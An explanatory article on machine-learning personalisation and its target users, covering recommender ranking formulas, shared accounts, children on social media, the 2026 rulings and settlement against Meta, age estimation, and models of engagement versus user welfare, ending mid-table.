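# Who machine-learning personalisation is for, and the harms when the target user is poorly specified

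## What personalisation is and how a system comes to have a target user

Personalisation means using data about a person or group to adapt a system's output to them. Video services personalise the rows of films on a home screen, shops personalise offers and sometimes prices, doctors use models that estimate each patient's risk, and chatbots carry details from one conversation into the next. Most of these systems now use machine learning, in which a program derives its predictions from past data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

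Each personalised system has a target user, the person or group its makers design, train and test it to benefit. The makers may never write down who that is. The target user comes from choices about data and goals, and if one of those choices is wrong, the system can run exactly as built and still serve someone else.

### Groups and individuals

Architects, marketers and computer scientists use "personalisation" to mean rather different things. In *Perspectives on Personalization*, Fan and Poole (2003) reviewed 102 works from six disciplines and defined personalisation broadly as a process that changes a system's functions, interface, content or distinctiveness to make it more relevant to "an individual or a category of individuals". A shop that shows winter coats to every visitor from Norway adapts to a category. The clothing company Lands' End, one of Fan and Poole's examples, adapted to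 individuals by letting customers order clothes cut to their own measurements. Machine-learning systems often do both, producing a separate output for each person based partly on age, country or language.

Fan and Poole also sorted systems by how the adaptation happens. Users can set options themselves, designers can write rules that place people in segments and anticipate what each segment needs, or the software can monitor behaviour and adjust to it, which they called the adaptive mode. A written rule has the advantage that people can point to it if they think it is wrong about them. Adaptive systems have few such rules. X (2026), the social network, says in the public description of its "For You" feed that its engineers have removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb. Assumptions about the user remain, but they are now in the data and the system's goal, where they are harder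 to see.

The same review distinguished four outlooks on what personalisation is for: creating a pleasant and workable physical or virtual space (architectural), connecting people (relational), providing tools that fit a task (instrumental), and offering goods and information relevant to each customer (commercial). For each outlook, Fan and Poole listed the motives of the designer and the user. In the commercial case, the designer wants more sales, a stronger brand and loyal customers, while the user wants convenience and good information. Fan and Poole granted that these aims sometimes conflict, but thought that strategies serving only the business would not last. This was a judgement rather than a finding, made in 2003, well before the large social feeds took their present form.

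### How a recommender system works

A recommender system picks and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, usually without the user searching for them. It starts from a record of the user's activity. For each request, for example, X's software fetches what the account holder recently liked, replied to and shared, and the list of accounts they follow.

The system uses the record to compute a user model, its internal representation of a person. Researchers once used the term for an explicit description. A 2002 definition quoted by Fan and Poole says that a user model represents a person's knowledge, goals and interests. Today it is usually a vector, a list of numbers, and nobody decides what each number stands for. One part of X's system turns the user's history into such a list, and another turns every post into a list of the same length. The system then measures how well the two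 match with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in corresponding positions and adds up the results. If each list had two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). The small version of the model that X released uses 256 numbers.

This matching exists because the largest catalogues run to hundreds of millions of items, and no single ranking model can go through them all for each request, as *Agentic AI* (2026) points out. It leaves a few hundred to a few thousand candidates in a typical system, according to Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. A second model then examines each candidate more closely. X's version predicts the probability of fifteen separate actions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report, and combines them into one score:

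$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Each weight $w_i$ sets how much an action counts, and unwelcome actions such as blocking get negative weights. X first published such a formula in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described it as the first from any major social media platform. The weights have changed since then, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed the values that a Business Insider reporter found in X's code in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link.

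The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like post A, a 1% chance that they will reply and a 0.1% chance that they will copy its link. Its score on those three actions is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. Post B, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.21. B ranks higher in the feed, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

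The software sorts the candidates by score, marks down repeated posts by the same author and shows the top of the list. It logs what the user does next, including scrolling past a post. Engineers train later versions of the model on such logs from many users at once, and the cycle repeats. The logs cover only items the system displayed, so they contain no evidence of how users would have responded to the rest.

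A system's objective is the quantity its makers train or tune it to maximise. X's feed has two objectives: training rewards accurate predictions of what people will do, and the ranking step maximises the weighted sum of those predictions. Both concern engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. According to *Agentic AI*, consumer recommenders of the mid-2000s aimed mainly at relevance and offered more of what a user had searched for or used before. Instagram replaced its chronological feed with an engagement-based one in 2016, and TikTok built its whole product around signals from each viewing session. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is loose enough that a system can increase engagement without improving user welfare, meaning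 how well off it leaves the person.

None of this shows that the personal data helped. To show that, the system has to be compared with a generic model, which is the same kind of model trained without the personal data. If a feed predicts 80% of clicks correctly and a list of the week's most popular videos predicts 78%, the feed is only two percentage points more accurate.

### Clinical models and chatbots

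A clinical prediction model takes a patient's record and returns a probability, such as the risk of a stroke within ten years. Unlike a recommender, it doesn't rank a catalogue, and its objective is normally to predict a medical event accurately, not to increase engagement. Greene and Shmueli (2019) note another difference in *How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?*, which is that the person who receives a recommender's score also makes the decision, while in medicine and law somebody else often does. A viewer can skip a bad recommendation, which gives the system feedback, but a patient may never see a risk estimate that is too low, and the event that would show it was wrong may be years away.

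Chatbots generate text instead of choosing from a list, and their user model can also be plain text. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) includes a prompt for using a language model as a recommender. The prompt contains the titles a user recently chose, with ratings, and fifty candidates to rank by how well they match what the user "will engage with next". A chatbot with memory, which receives information from earlier conversations in later ones, can take in personal data the same way. Changing a note in that memory can change the chatbot's answers without retraining. Developers also adapt chatbots through preference fine-tuning, which is further training on people's choices between answers. These choices commonly come from many people, and the resulting model serves everyone.

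### Five choices that specify a target user

The makers of every personalisation system decide five things, deliberately or by default: whom the record represents, which signal counts as preference, whose data they pool, which groups they distinguish, and whose interests the objective includes. For example, two parents, their seven-year-old daughter and a grandfather might share a television and a single account on its video app.

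The app keeps one viewing history for the whole account, with cartoons from the afternoon, cookery from the early evening and war documentaries from late at night. The user model built from this history does not match any of the people watching. Separate profiles would help if everyone remembered to switch to their own.

The next step is to choose a signal to rank by. Short-video services use expected watch time, the share of a video that people finish, and reactions such as comments and likes, according to *The Layout Is the Model* (2025). Suppose the household's app does the same. The grandfather falls asleep at ten and the app plays on until midnight, which the log records as two hours of viewing. The mother learns how to bleed a radiator in forty seconds and leaves, which the log records as an abandoned video. The company could ask people instead. YouTube surveys users about past recommendations,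 and Facebook has asked whether individual posts were worth their time. But surveys reach a very small fraction of users, so companies commonly train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Stray and colleagues note that this model also relies on behaviour.

One family produces too little data to train a model, so the company trains one model on many people's data, and each person's output then depends on the others' data. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on social media feeds, cites a summary that describes the method as based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The system's designers decide what counts as similar. Greene and Shmueli observe that engineers set the cut-off for a user's "nearest neighbours" to minimise prediction error, not to reflect a shared social identity. If the family speaks Welsh at home and most accounts with the same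 cartoons in their viewing history belong to English-speaking families, the system will fill the gaps in the family's record with English-speaking families' habits.

If the app distinguishes only between children and adults, the grandfather shares a category with his daughter and son-in-law. This can distort even the measurement of what he likes. Stray and colleagues give the example of older users who read more slowly, so time spent on a page overstates their satisfaction. A model that used age band as a group attribute, a category by which it adjusts its predictions, could correct for this, though such attributes can also make predictions worse for some groups.

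The objective, expected watch time, reflects the company's interest in selling advertisements or keeping subscribers and part of the family's interest in being entertained, but not the parents' wish to have their daughter in bed by eight. Video makers have a stake too, since they want their work at the top of the list. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) models a platform with one user and two producers, and treats the user's benefit and the producers' average benefit as separate goals for which the platform could set its weights. Stray and colleagues also count non-users among those affected. In Greene and Shmueli's 2019 description of Instagram's Explore page, engineers rather than users set the weights.

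A good decision on one of these points does not fix a bad decision on another. If the company replaced watch time with a satisfaction survey, for example, the answers would still come from whoever was holding the remote control.

### Whether a unique score is a personal one

*Putting the Person Back Into Personalization* observes that, in ordinary English, to personalise something is to tailor it for a specific person with quirks of character and taste. Greene and Shmueli doubt that machine learning does this. They fault even Fan and Poole's (2006) classification, *What Is Personalization?*, for overlooking that the user is a person.

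They describe how a person becomes a vector. An app records only a small part of what someone does. Engineers convert that part into a table, losing information, then keep the features that improve prediction and drop the rest as noise or redundancy. The result is a point in space, and similarity between people becomes distance between points. The point reflects beliefs, intentions and reasons only as far as they show up in behaviour. Yet people explain their actions by their reasons, which come partly from moral and social identity. Two viewers can watch the same diet videos, one to write a school essay and the other because of an eating disorder, and be represented by nearly the same point.

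Giving each user a different number does not fix this, because adding a random digit to everybody's score could do the same. Greene and Shmueli therefore make uniqueness only one of six dimensions of personalisation. The others are the use of personal data, accuracy, respect for a person's control over their public self, fidelity to the person's own reasons, and the moral importance of the setting. Greene and Shmueli do not say how to weigh the six against one another, and their paper is a conceptual argument without an experiment.

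A prediction can be useful even when the system making it doesn't understand the person. The best evidence, which Greene and Shmueli themselves recount, is a 2019 experiment by Yeomans and colleagues on jokes. A simple system that compared people's ratings predicted how much a person would like each joke more accurately than that person's friends or spouse did. Greene and Shmueli object that the researchers had already done the hardest part by hand, by choosing twelve jokes to suit the participants' language and country. This limits the result, but the comparison still holds because the friends and spouses judged from the same twelve jokes. Large recommenders also now do much of the narrowing themselves, though people still contribute by opening a comedy app rather than a news app.

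How convincing the reply is depends on what the system predicts. A person's rating of a joke is very close to what they want from a joke. A risk score that leads a doctor to find a disease early helps the patient, even if it leaves out everything the patient considers important about their life. But an accurate forecast that the grandfather's account will run for two more hours doesn't help him while he is asleep. When the output is a bail amount, one of Greene and Shmueli's own cases, a defendant may reasonably want a court to consider their reasons, however accurate the score is.

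## When the person at the screen is not the person the system assumes

A recommender cannot directly detect who is using it. It records each click and each minute of viewing under an identifier, which on a television app is usually the account or profile. On a website where nobody has logged in, the identifier may be a cookie (a small file stored in the browser) or an advertising number assigned to the phone. The system combines everything recorded under one identifier into one user model, so in practice it treats each identifier as one user.

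Personalisation works well enough when one adult uses each account and that adult's life stays much the same. It works less well for a family sharing an account, or for someone whose life has just changed. It can also fail a child who has their own account with the right date of birth, because its makers built and tuned it on data from all its users.

### Several people on one account

A common kind of recommender scores a new programme by adding up its similarity to everything in the account's history. Suppose a household shares one television account. The daughter has watched sixty cartoons, each with a similarity of 0.1 to a new cartoon, and her grandfather has watched five war documentaries, each with a similarity of 0.8 to a new documentary. The cartoon scores 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the documentary scores 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cartoon ranks first, although the documentary matches the grandfather's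 taste much more closely than the cartoon matches the daughter's.

When people share an account, one person's history can crowd out everyone else's, which Verstrepen and Goethals (2015), in *Top-N Recommendation for Shared Accounts*, called the dominance problem. The system may also recommend items that everyone finds tolerable but nobody wants. Even a good mixed list leaves each person to work out which items are for them. Their method finds the part of the history that best supports each candidate item, so five documentaries can justify a recommendation on their own, and then picks a list that covers the whole history. When they tested it on artificial shared accounts, made by merging the records of separate users, fewer people received no relevant recommendations than under the standard method. The merged users probably differ more than family members do, so the gain in a real household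 may be smaller.

### Profiles that are out of date

In December 2018, Gillian Brockell, a journalist at the *Washington Post*, wrote an open letter to technology companies about advertisements based on an outdated profile of her. While pregnant, she had used pregnancy hashtags and clicked on advertisements for maternity clothes. After her son was stillborn, the advertisements kept coming. When she marked them as not relevant, she began to get advertisements for nursing bras and other products for new mothers.

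Advertising systems collect far more data about a pregnancy than about its loss. A woman who stops clicking on maternity clothes may have a new baby or be grieving, and the first is far more common. Giving less weight to old data would not have helped Brockell much, because her data were recent.

Sometimes the outdated information is in other people's records. *"Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?"* (Pinter et al., 2019) draws on interviews with 19 people about upsetting encounters with former partners on Facebook. Some had already unfriended or blocked the person, but Facebook's feed, "Memories" feature and friend suggestions still drew on mutual friends and old photographs. The researchers recruited people who had had such encounters, so the interviews show how the encounters happen but not how common they are.

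### Children on a system tuned for everyone

Children are the most serious case. Some use accounts they are not supposed to have. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, nearly 40% of children aged 8 to 12 used social media, although Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bars anyone under 13. Older children can have their own accounts but are a minority of users. Meta's internal data for March 2024, cited in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), show 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state and 1,030,640 adults, so about one user in six was a teenager.

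A model trained on both groups can still learn that teenagers behave differently, and its predictions about them may be quite accurate, but the problem is what those predictions are used for. The court found that Meta used ranking designed to maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers, and quoted an internal presentation from June 2023 stating that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". What keeps people engaged can be bad for them at any age, but a teenager may find it harder to stop. Meta's researchers made this point in a May 2020 presentation, which described the teenage brain as about 80% mature, with judgement and foresight among the abilities still developing. An August 2022 internal presentation reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were on the app at hours when most people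 would be losing sleep.

Meta had studied its teenage users in some detail, and knowing their ages better would not by itself have changed what their feeds were built to maximise. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, told the court that the company could have ranked posts for educational or safety goals, asked users more often what they valued, or measured value over longer periods than its usual short experiments.

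Children also appear in other people's recommendations. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram showed to adults who had behaved inappropriately towards minors, and found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In those cases the system had correctly identified the account holder's interest, and the harm fell on the teenager whose account it recommended.

### The verdicts and rulings of 2026

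Two juries returned verdicts against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026, and they had answered different questions.

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. On 25 March the jury decided that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube also records that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm and that the company failed to warn of the danger. Ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies, according to Good Morning America. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the case was about her depression and anxiety, and that the jury awarded $3 million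 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

Meta and Google asked for a new trial, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June. The companies relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl answered that the law does not address the companies' own design choices and that the court had repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar (2026). She also found ample evidence for the verdict, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

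A New Mexico jury had to decide whether Meta misled people about the risks of its platforms. On 24 March it found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed, so the number of violations doesn't show how many children were injured.

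Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the question of harm in the second phase, without a jury. On 6 August he found that Meta's platforms were a cause of, and a substantial contributing factor to, a youth mental health crisis in the state, and amounted to a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. He also accepted that other companies and other conditions contributed to the crisis, and that the platforms are valuable to many people.

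Education Week (2026) reported that Biedscheid's order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, requires warnings and restricts chatbots. Meta must also hide like counts by default on minors' accounts, and may not recommend a child's account to an adult's. But Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that competitors use them too, and that restricting only Meta's would harm the company. This is a strange outcome, because the court found that features built to maximise engagement harm teenagers but let the ranking continue. Meta said it would appeal.

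In the largest case, states alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled families about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). In June, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the claims to trial because the facts about deception, design and under-age users were in dispute. The trial opened on 18 August. The two sides settled on 26 August, before a verdict, and she approved the settlement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

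Meta will pay about $17 billion over ten years, or $18 billion by its own count, which apparently includes a large award for Texas (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments.

Meta does not admit wrongdoing in the agreement (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), and no jury decided whether the states' allegations were true. The agreement does not stop individuals and school districts from pursuing their own claims.

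### What teenagers get by default

The agreement took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026). Some protections apply to every user Meta classes as 13 to 17, while others apply only once someone chooses them. The table is based on descriptions by Meta (2026), the California Attorney General, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that opposes the deal.

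| Protection | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | On by default; only a parent can lift it |
| No access from midnight to 6 am | On by default; only a parent can lift it |
| No push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, or from 8 am to 3 pm on school days | On by default |
| Hidden like counts, private accounts, content suitable for ages 13 and over | On by default |
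| Prompts every 15 minutes of continuous use, pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Automatic |
| No cosmetic surgery filters | Automatic |
| Non-personalised feed | Off until the teenager chooses it; a parent can require it |
| Autoplay turned off | Off until the teenager chooses it; a parent can require it |

Messaging is exempt from the two-hour limit and the night block, and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit. The non-personalised feed shows posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order, and Meta has until late December 2026 to offer it.

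The default protections mostly control when and for how long teenagers use the apps. Personalised ranking stays on until somebody turns it off, so a teenager who changes nothing still gets it for up to two hours a day. The Electronic Privacy Information Center makes this its main complaint in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and adds that Meta may continue collecting the behavioural data that such ranking needs. Meta must show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off the personalised feed and autoplay, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026), but how many will accept is unknown.

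A parent who links accounts to supervise a teenager can relax the limits, but also receives the usernames of the teenager's connections and of the people who message the teenager, and chooses the teenager's feed. EFF argues that time limits and a chronological feed are useful tools that every user should have and control. For a teenager who does not want a parent to know whom they talk to, a longer time limit may not be worth the loss of privacy.

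### Whether the platforms cause the harm

Biedscheid's finding rested partly on a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used the survey and published research to estimate that 26% of young people in the state with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He also estimated that one in ten of all the state's children aged 11 to 17 had some kind of mental health concern because of social media.

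Ward's percentages are attributable fractions. If 30% of heavy users and 20% of light users have symptoms, the extra ten points, a third of the heavy users' cases, are attributed to social media. This is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have been alike. Ward adjusted for the other differences that the survey recorded, but a survey from a single year cannot show whether heavy use came before the low mood or after it. His categories were also broad. Nearly half of all children in the age range had at least one concern, since one child in ten amounted to 21% of those who did.

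Following the same children over time helps show whether heavier social media use comes before depressive symptoms or after them. Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. The association was small. A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

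Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. That evidence included testimony from Kimothi Cain, a psychiatrist whose clinic found through screening that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children it treated. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a civil court decides whether something probably contributed to a harm, and the court can reach that conclusion while the science is still unsettled.

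Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a sceptical commentary, quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. She believes that a small number of people cannot stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives. "Addiction" may be the right word for them, in her view, but it is wrong for the vast majority. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. There is fairly good evidence that the platforms have made some vulnerable teenagers worse, but Ward's state-wide percentages look far more exact than the data behind them justify.

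None of this evidence isolates the effect of personalised ranking. Nagata's and Cheng's teams measured how much children used social media, not what a ranking model chose for them. People who give up an app in an experiment lose the feed, notifications, like counts and friends' messages all at once. The Los Angeles verdict form covers "design or operation" as a whole, and the New Mexico court treated recommendations, autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and likes as a group. Sonia Livingstone, who leads a research centre on children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told the Associated Press that the evidence for each feature on its own will be weaker, because the features affect children in combination.

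A direct test would randomly assign teenagers to a personalised or a chronological feed and keep everything else the same. The settlement will not produce this test by itself, because teenagers who choose the non-personalised feed will differ from those who don't. But if Meta sent its reminders about that feed to a random half of teenagers first, researchers could compare the two halves. The settlement also sets up an independent research foundation, with which Meta will share data from consenting users.

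### Estimating a user's age

Every protection in the settlement depends on sorting users correctly into under 13, 13 to 17, and adult. Until now Meta has mostly relied on the birth date people enter when they sign up, which a child can get round by choosing an earlier year. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, Meta must apply a method of age assurance to every user in the states covered. It may license a commercial product or build its own, and it has agreed to consider age signals from Apple's and Google's phones and app stores. New users who have not been checked within 14 days get a teenager's account, whatever age they gave.

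One common method estimates age from a photograph of the face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024 and reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification* that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. With an error of that size, a program can easily estimate a 16-year-old's age as 19.

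A company can compensate for errors in age estimates by moving the cutoff. If it accepts people as adults only when their estimated age is 21 or more, fewer 16-year-olds will pass as adults, but more 19-year-olds will be put in teenagers' accounts. The settlement limits how many minors may be classed as adults. Commercial methods may pass no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta's own methods get looser limits, which tighten after two years to 10% and 5%. As EFF points out, the settlement doesn't limit how many adults a method may class as minors and gives those adults only a right of appeal. Meta therefore has a reason to set the cutoff high.

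User numbers from New Mexico, which is not part of the settlement, give an idea of the scale. If the state's 195,453 teenage users were spread evenly over the five years of age, the commercial limits would allow about 11,300 of them to pass as adults. A method that misjudged 5% of the state's adult users would put about 51,500 of them into teen accounts.

Misjudging a user's age causes different harms depending on the direction of the error. A 15-year-old classed as an adult loses the time limit, the night block and the protection from strangers' messages. An adult classed as 15 cannot open Instagram after midnight and may lose access to some posts about sexual health, which EFF says Meta's content rules have wrongly restricted before. To correct the error, the adult has to appeal, which may mean handing over more personal data. A 13-year-old classed as 12 loses the account.

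To catch mistakes, Meta must also monitor the behaviour of accounts it has already classed as adult for signs that a teenager got round the check. EFF objects to this as surveillance. EPIC, which has long supported age checks that protect privacy, welcomes the settlement's yearly independent audits and its rules on deleting the data.

Even a perfect estimate would apply to the account, whoever is holding the phone. A ten-year-old who borrows her mother's phone gets her mother's feed, with no time limit.

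## Reading what people want from what they do

Even when a recommender has identified exactly who is watching, it must still work out what that person wants, and most recommenders infer this from behaviour. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, while a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. Feeds rely mainly on revealed preferences because surveys reach so few users.

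Inferring "she wanted it" from "she watched it" assumes that people choose what is good for them, which they often do. Somebody who compares walking boots for a week, buys a pair and keeps them probably wanted those boots. The assumption is weaker when people choose without thinking, or when the log leaves out some of the downsides. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives the example of a person who sits in traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant across town and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. The trip would look like a success in a record of visits.

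### Two videos

Suppose the mother in the household with the shared television has the app to herself one evening. Each minute she could spend on something else is worth one point to her. A three-minute video on fixing a dripping tap is worth ten points, because it saves her a plumber's bill. A reel of people falling off boats is worth eight points, nearly all of which she gets in the first few minutes, but each clip leads straight into the next and she typically watches for twelve minutes.

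| Video | Minutes watched | Benefit | Cost of her time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap repair | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Boat reel | 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

The boat reel ranks first by viewing time, but the tap repair ranks first by value to her. The reel produces four times as much viewing, yet leaves her worse off than switching the television off would. Watching it also adds twelve minutes to her history as evidence that she likes boat reels.

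Viewing time can rank videos correctly. If every minute of either video gave her 1.5 points, twelve minutes would leave her six points better off and three minutes only 1.5, so the longer video should rank first. The ranking fails here because the reel gives her much less per minute and she keeps watching after she stops enjoying it.

### Why a long session can carry little value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this kind of viewing to a party guest emptying a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. The paper's mathematical model assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

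Each user in the model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If an item makes system 1 want another, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 may prolong the visit.

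Four quantities determine the outcome:

- $\bar v$, the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested;
- $W$, the value of spending the same time elsewhere;
- $q$, the "span", which is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more;
- $p$, the "moreishness", which is the probability that an item makes system 1 want another.

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user watches $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. After system 2 has had enough, system 1 carries on for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Each of these costs the user $W$ and gives nothing in return. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are therefore:

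$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. With $W = 1$ and $\bar v = 1.5$, for example:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
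| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of six items, but one is worth twice as much to the user as the other. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen to 7.5 items, at which point a visit is worth nothing to the user, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes. It would explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

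A documentary may be gripping because it is good, so more moreish content can also be better. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 1.5 + p$. The user then does best at a moreishness of about 0.55, watching about six items a visit. Engagement keeps rising until moreishness reaches about 0.87, where the user watches about twelve items a visit and gains nothing overall. A company that steadily increased moreishness up to that point would help its users at first and harm them later, while its engagement figures rose throughout.

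In the model, the most engaging content may not be the best for the user for one of two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising user welfare.

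A company could find out which situation it is in by asking a sample of users how satisfied they were after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. The number of people who choose to visit is also informative, because in the model system 2 makes that decision.

The model simplifies by treating users' tastes as fixed, although a feed may change them, and by assuming that people can accurately predict how much a visit will be worth. It shows that engagement can rise while welfare falls, but not how often this happens.

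### When creators respond to the ranking

So far the videos have stayed the same whatever the ranking, but people who make videos for a living adapt to it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations and can increase engagement in two ways. They can improve quality, which viewers like, or use tricks such as clickbait headlines, which viewers dislike but which cost creators less. In one version of the model, each item's engagement and its value to the viewer are:

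$$\text{engagement} = \text{quality} + \text{tricks} \qquad \text{value} = \text{baseline} + \text{quality} - \frac{\text{tricks}}{\text{tolerance}}$$

The baseline is what an item is worth if its creator makes no effort, and viewers skip anything with a negative value. Suppose the baseline and every viewer's tolerance are both 1, and tricks take no effort. A creator who adds no quality can add tricks of 1 before viewers skip the item. A creator who adds quality of 0.5 can add tricks of 1.5 and wins the recommendation, with an engagement of 2 against 1. Both items are worth 0 to the viewer. If the platform recommends at random instead, neither quality nor tricks improves a creator's chances, so creators add neither and viewers get the baseline value of 1.

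Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves viewers worse off than random recommendation when all viewers tolerate tricks equally, tricks take less effort than quality, and effortless content still has some value. If effortless content has no value, viewers gain nothing under either system. When two groups of viewers differ in tolerance, either system can be better for viewers. In the paper's examples, engagement ranking does better when the groups are fairly similar and worse when they are far apart. It can do better partly because an item the less tolerant group barely accepts still has some value for the other group.

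This is weaker evidence against real feeds than it sounds. The random system in the model chooses only among items that the viewer would find worth watching, so the worst are already excluded. The model's viewers also differ only in how much they mind tricks, while a real recommender has to tell football fans from opera fans, which a truly random pick from hundreds of millions of videos would do very badly. But the result does point to a harm that most comparisons miss, because ranking today's videos in two different ways can't show what creators would have made under the other ranking.

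In the model, when viewers have equal tolerance, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what they watch, because creators still need tricks to win recommendations and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, may improve quality by making the formula easier to exploit. They also construct a case, with many levels of tolerance, in which ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement does.

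### What Twitter's ranking chose

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the engagement-based ranking on Twitter, now X, with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Some took part more than once, giving 1,730 sets of answers.

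A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each participant, covering the page so that participants couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological results across participants.

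| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
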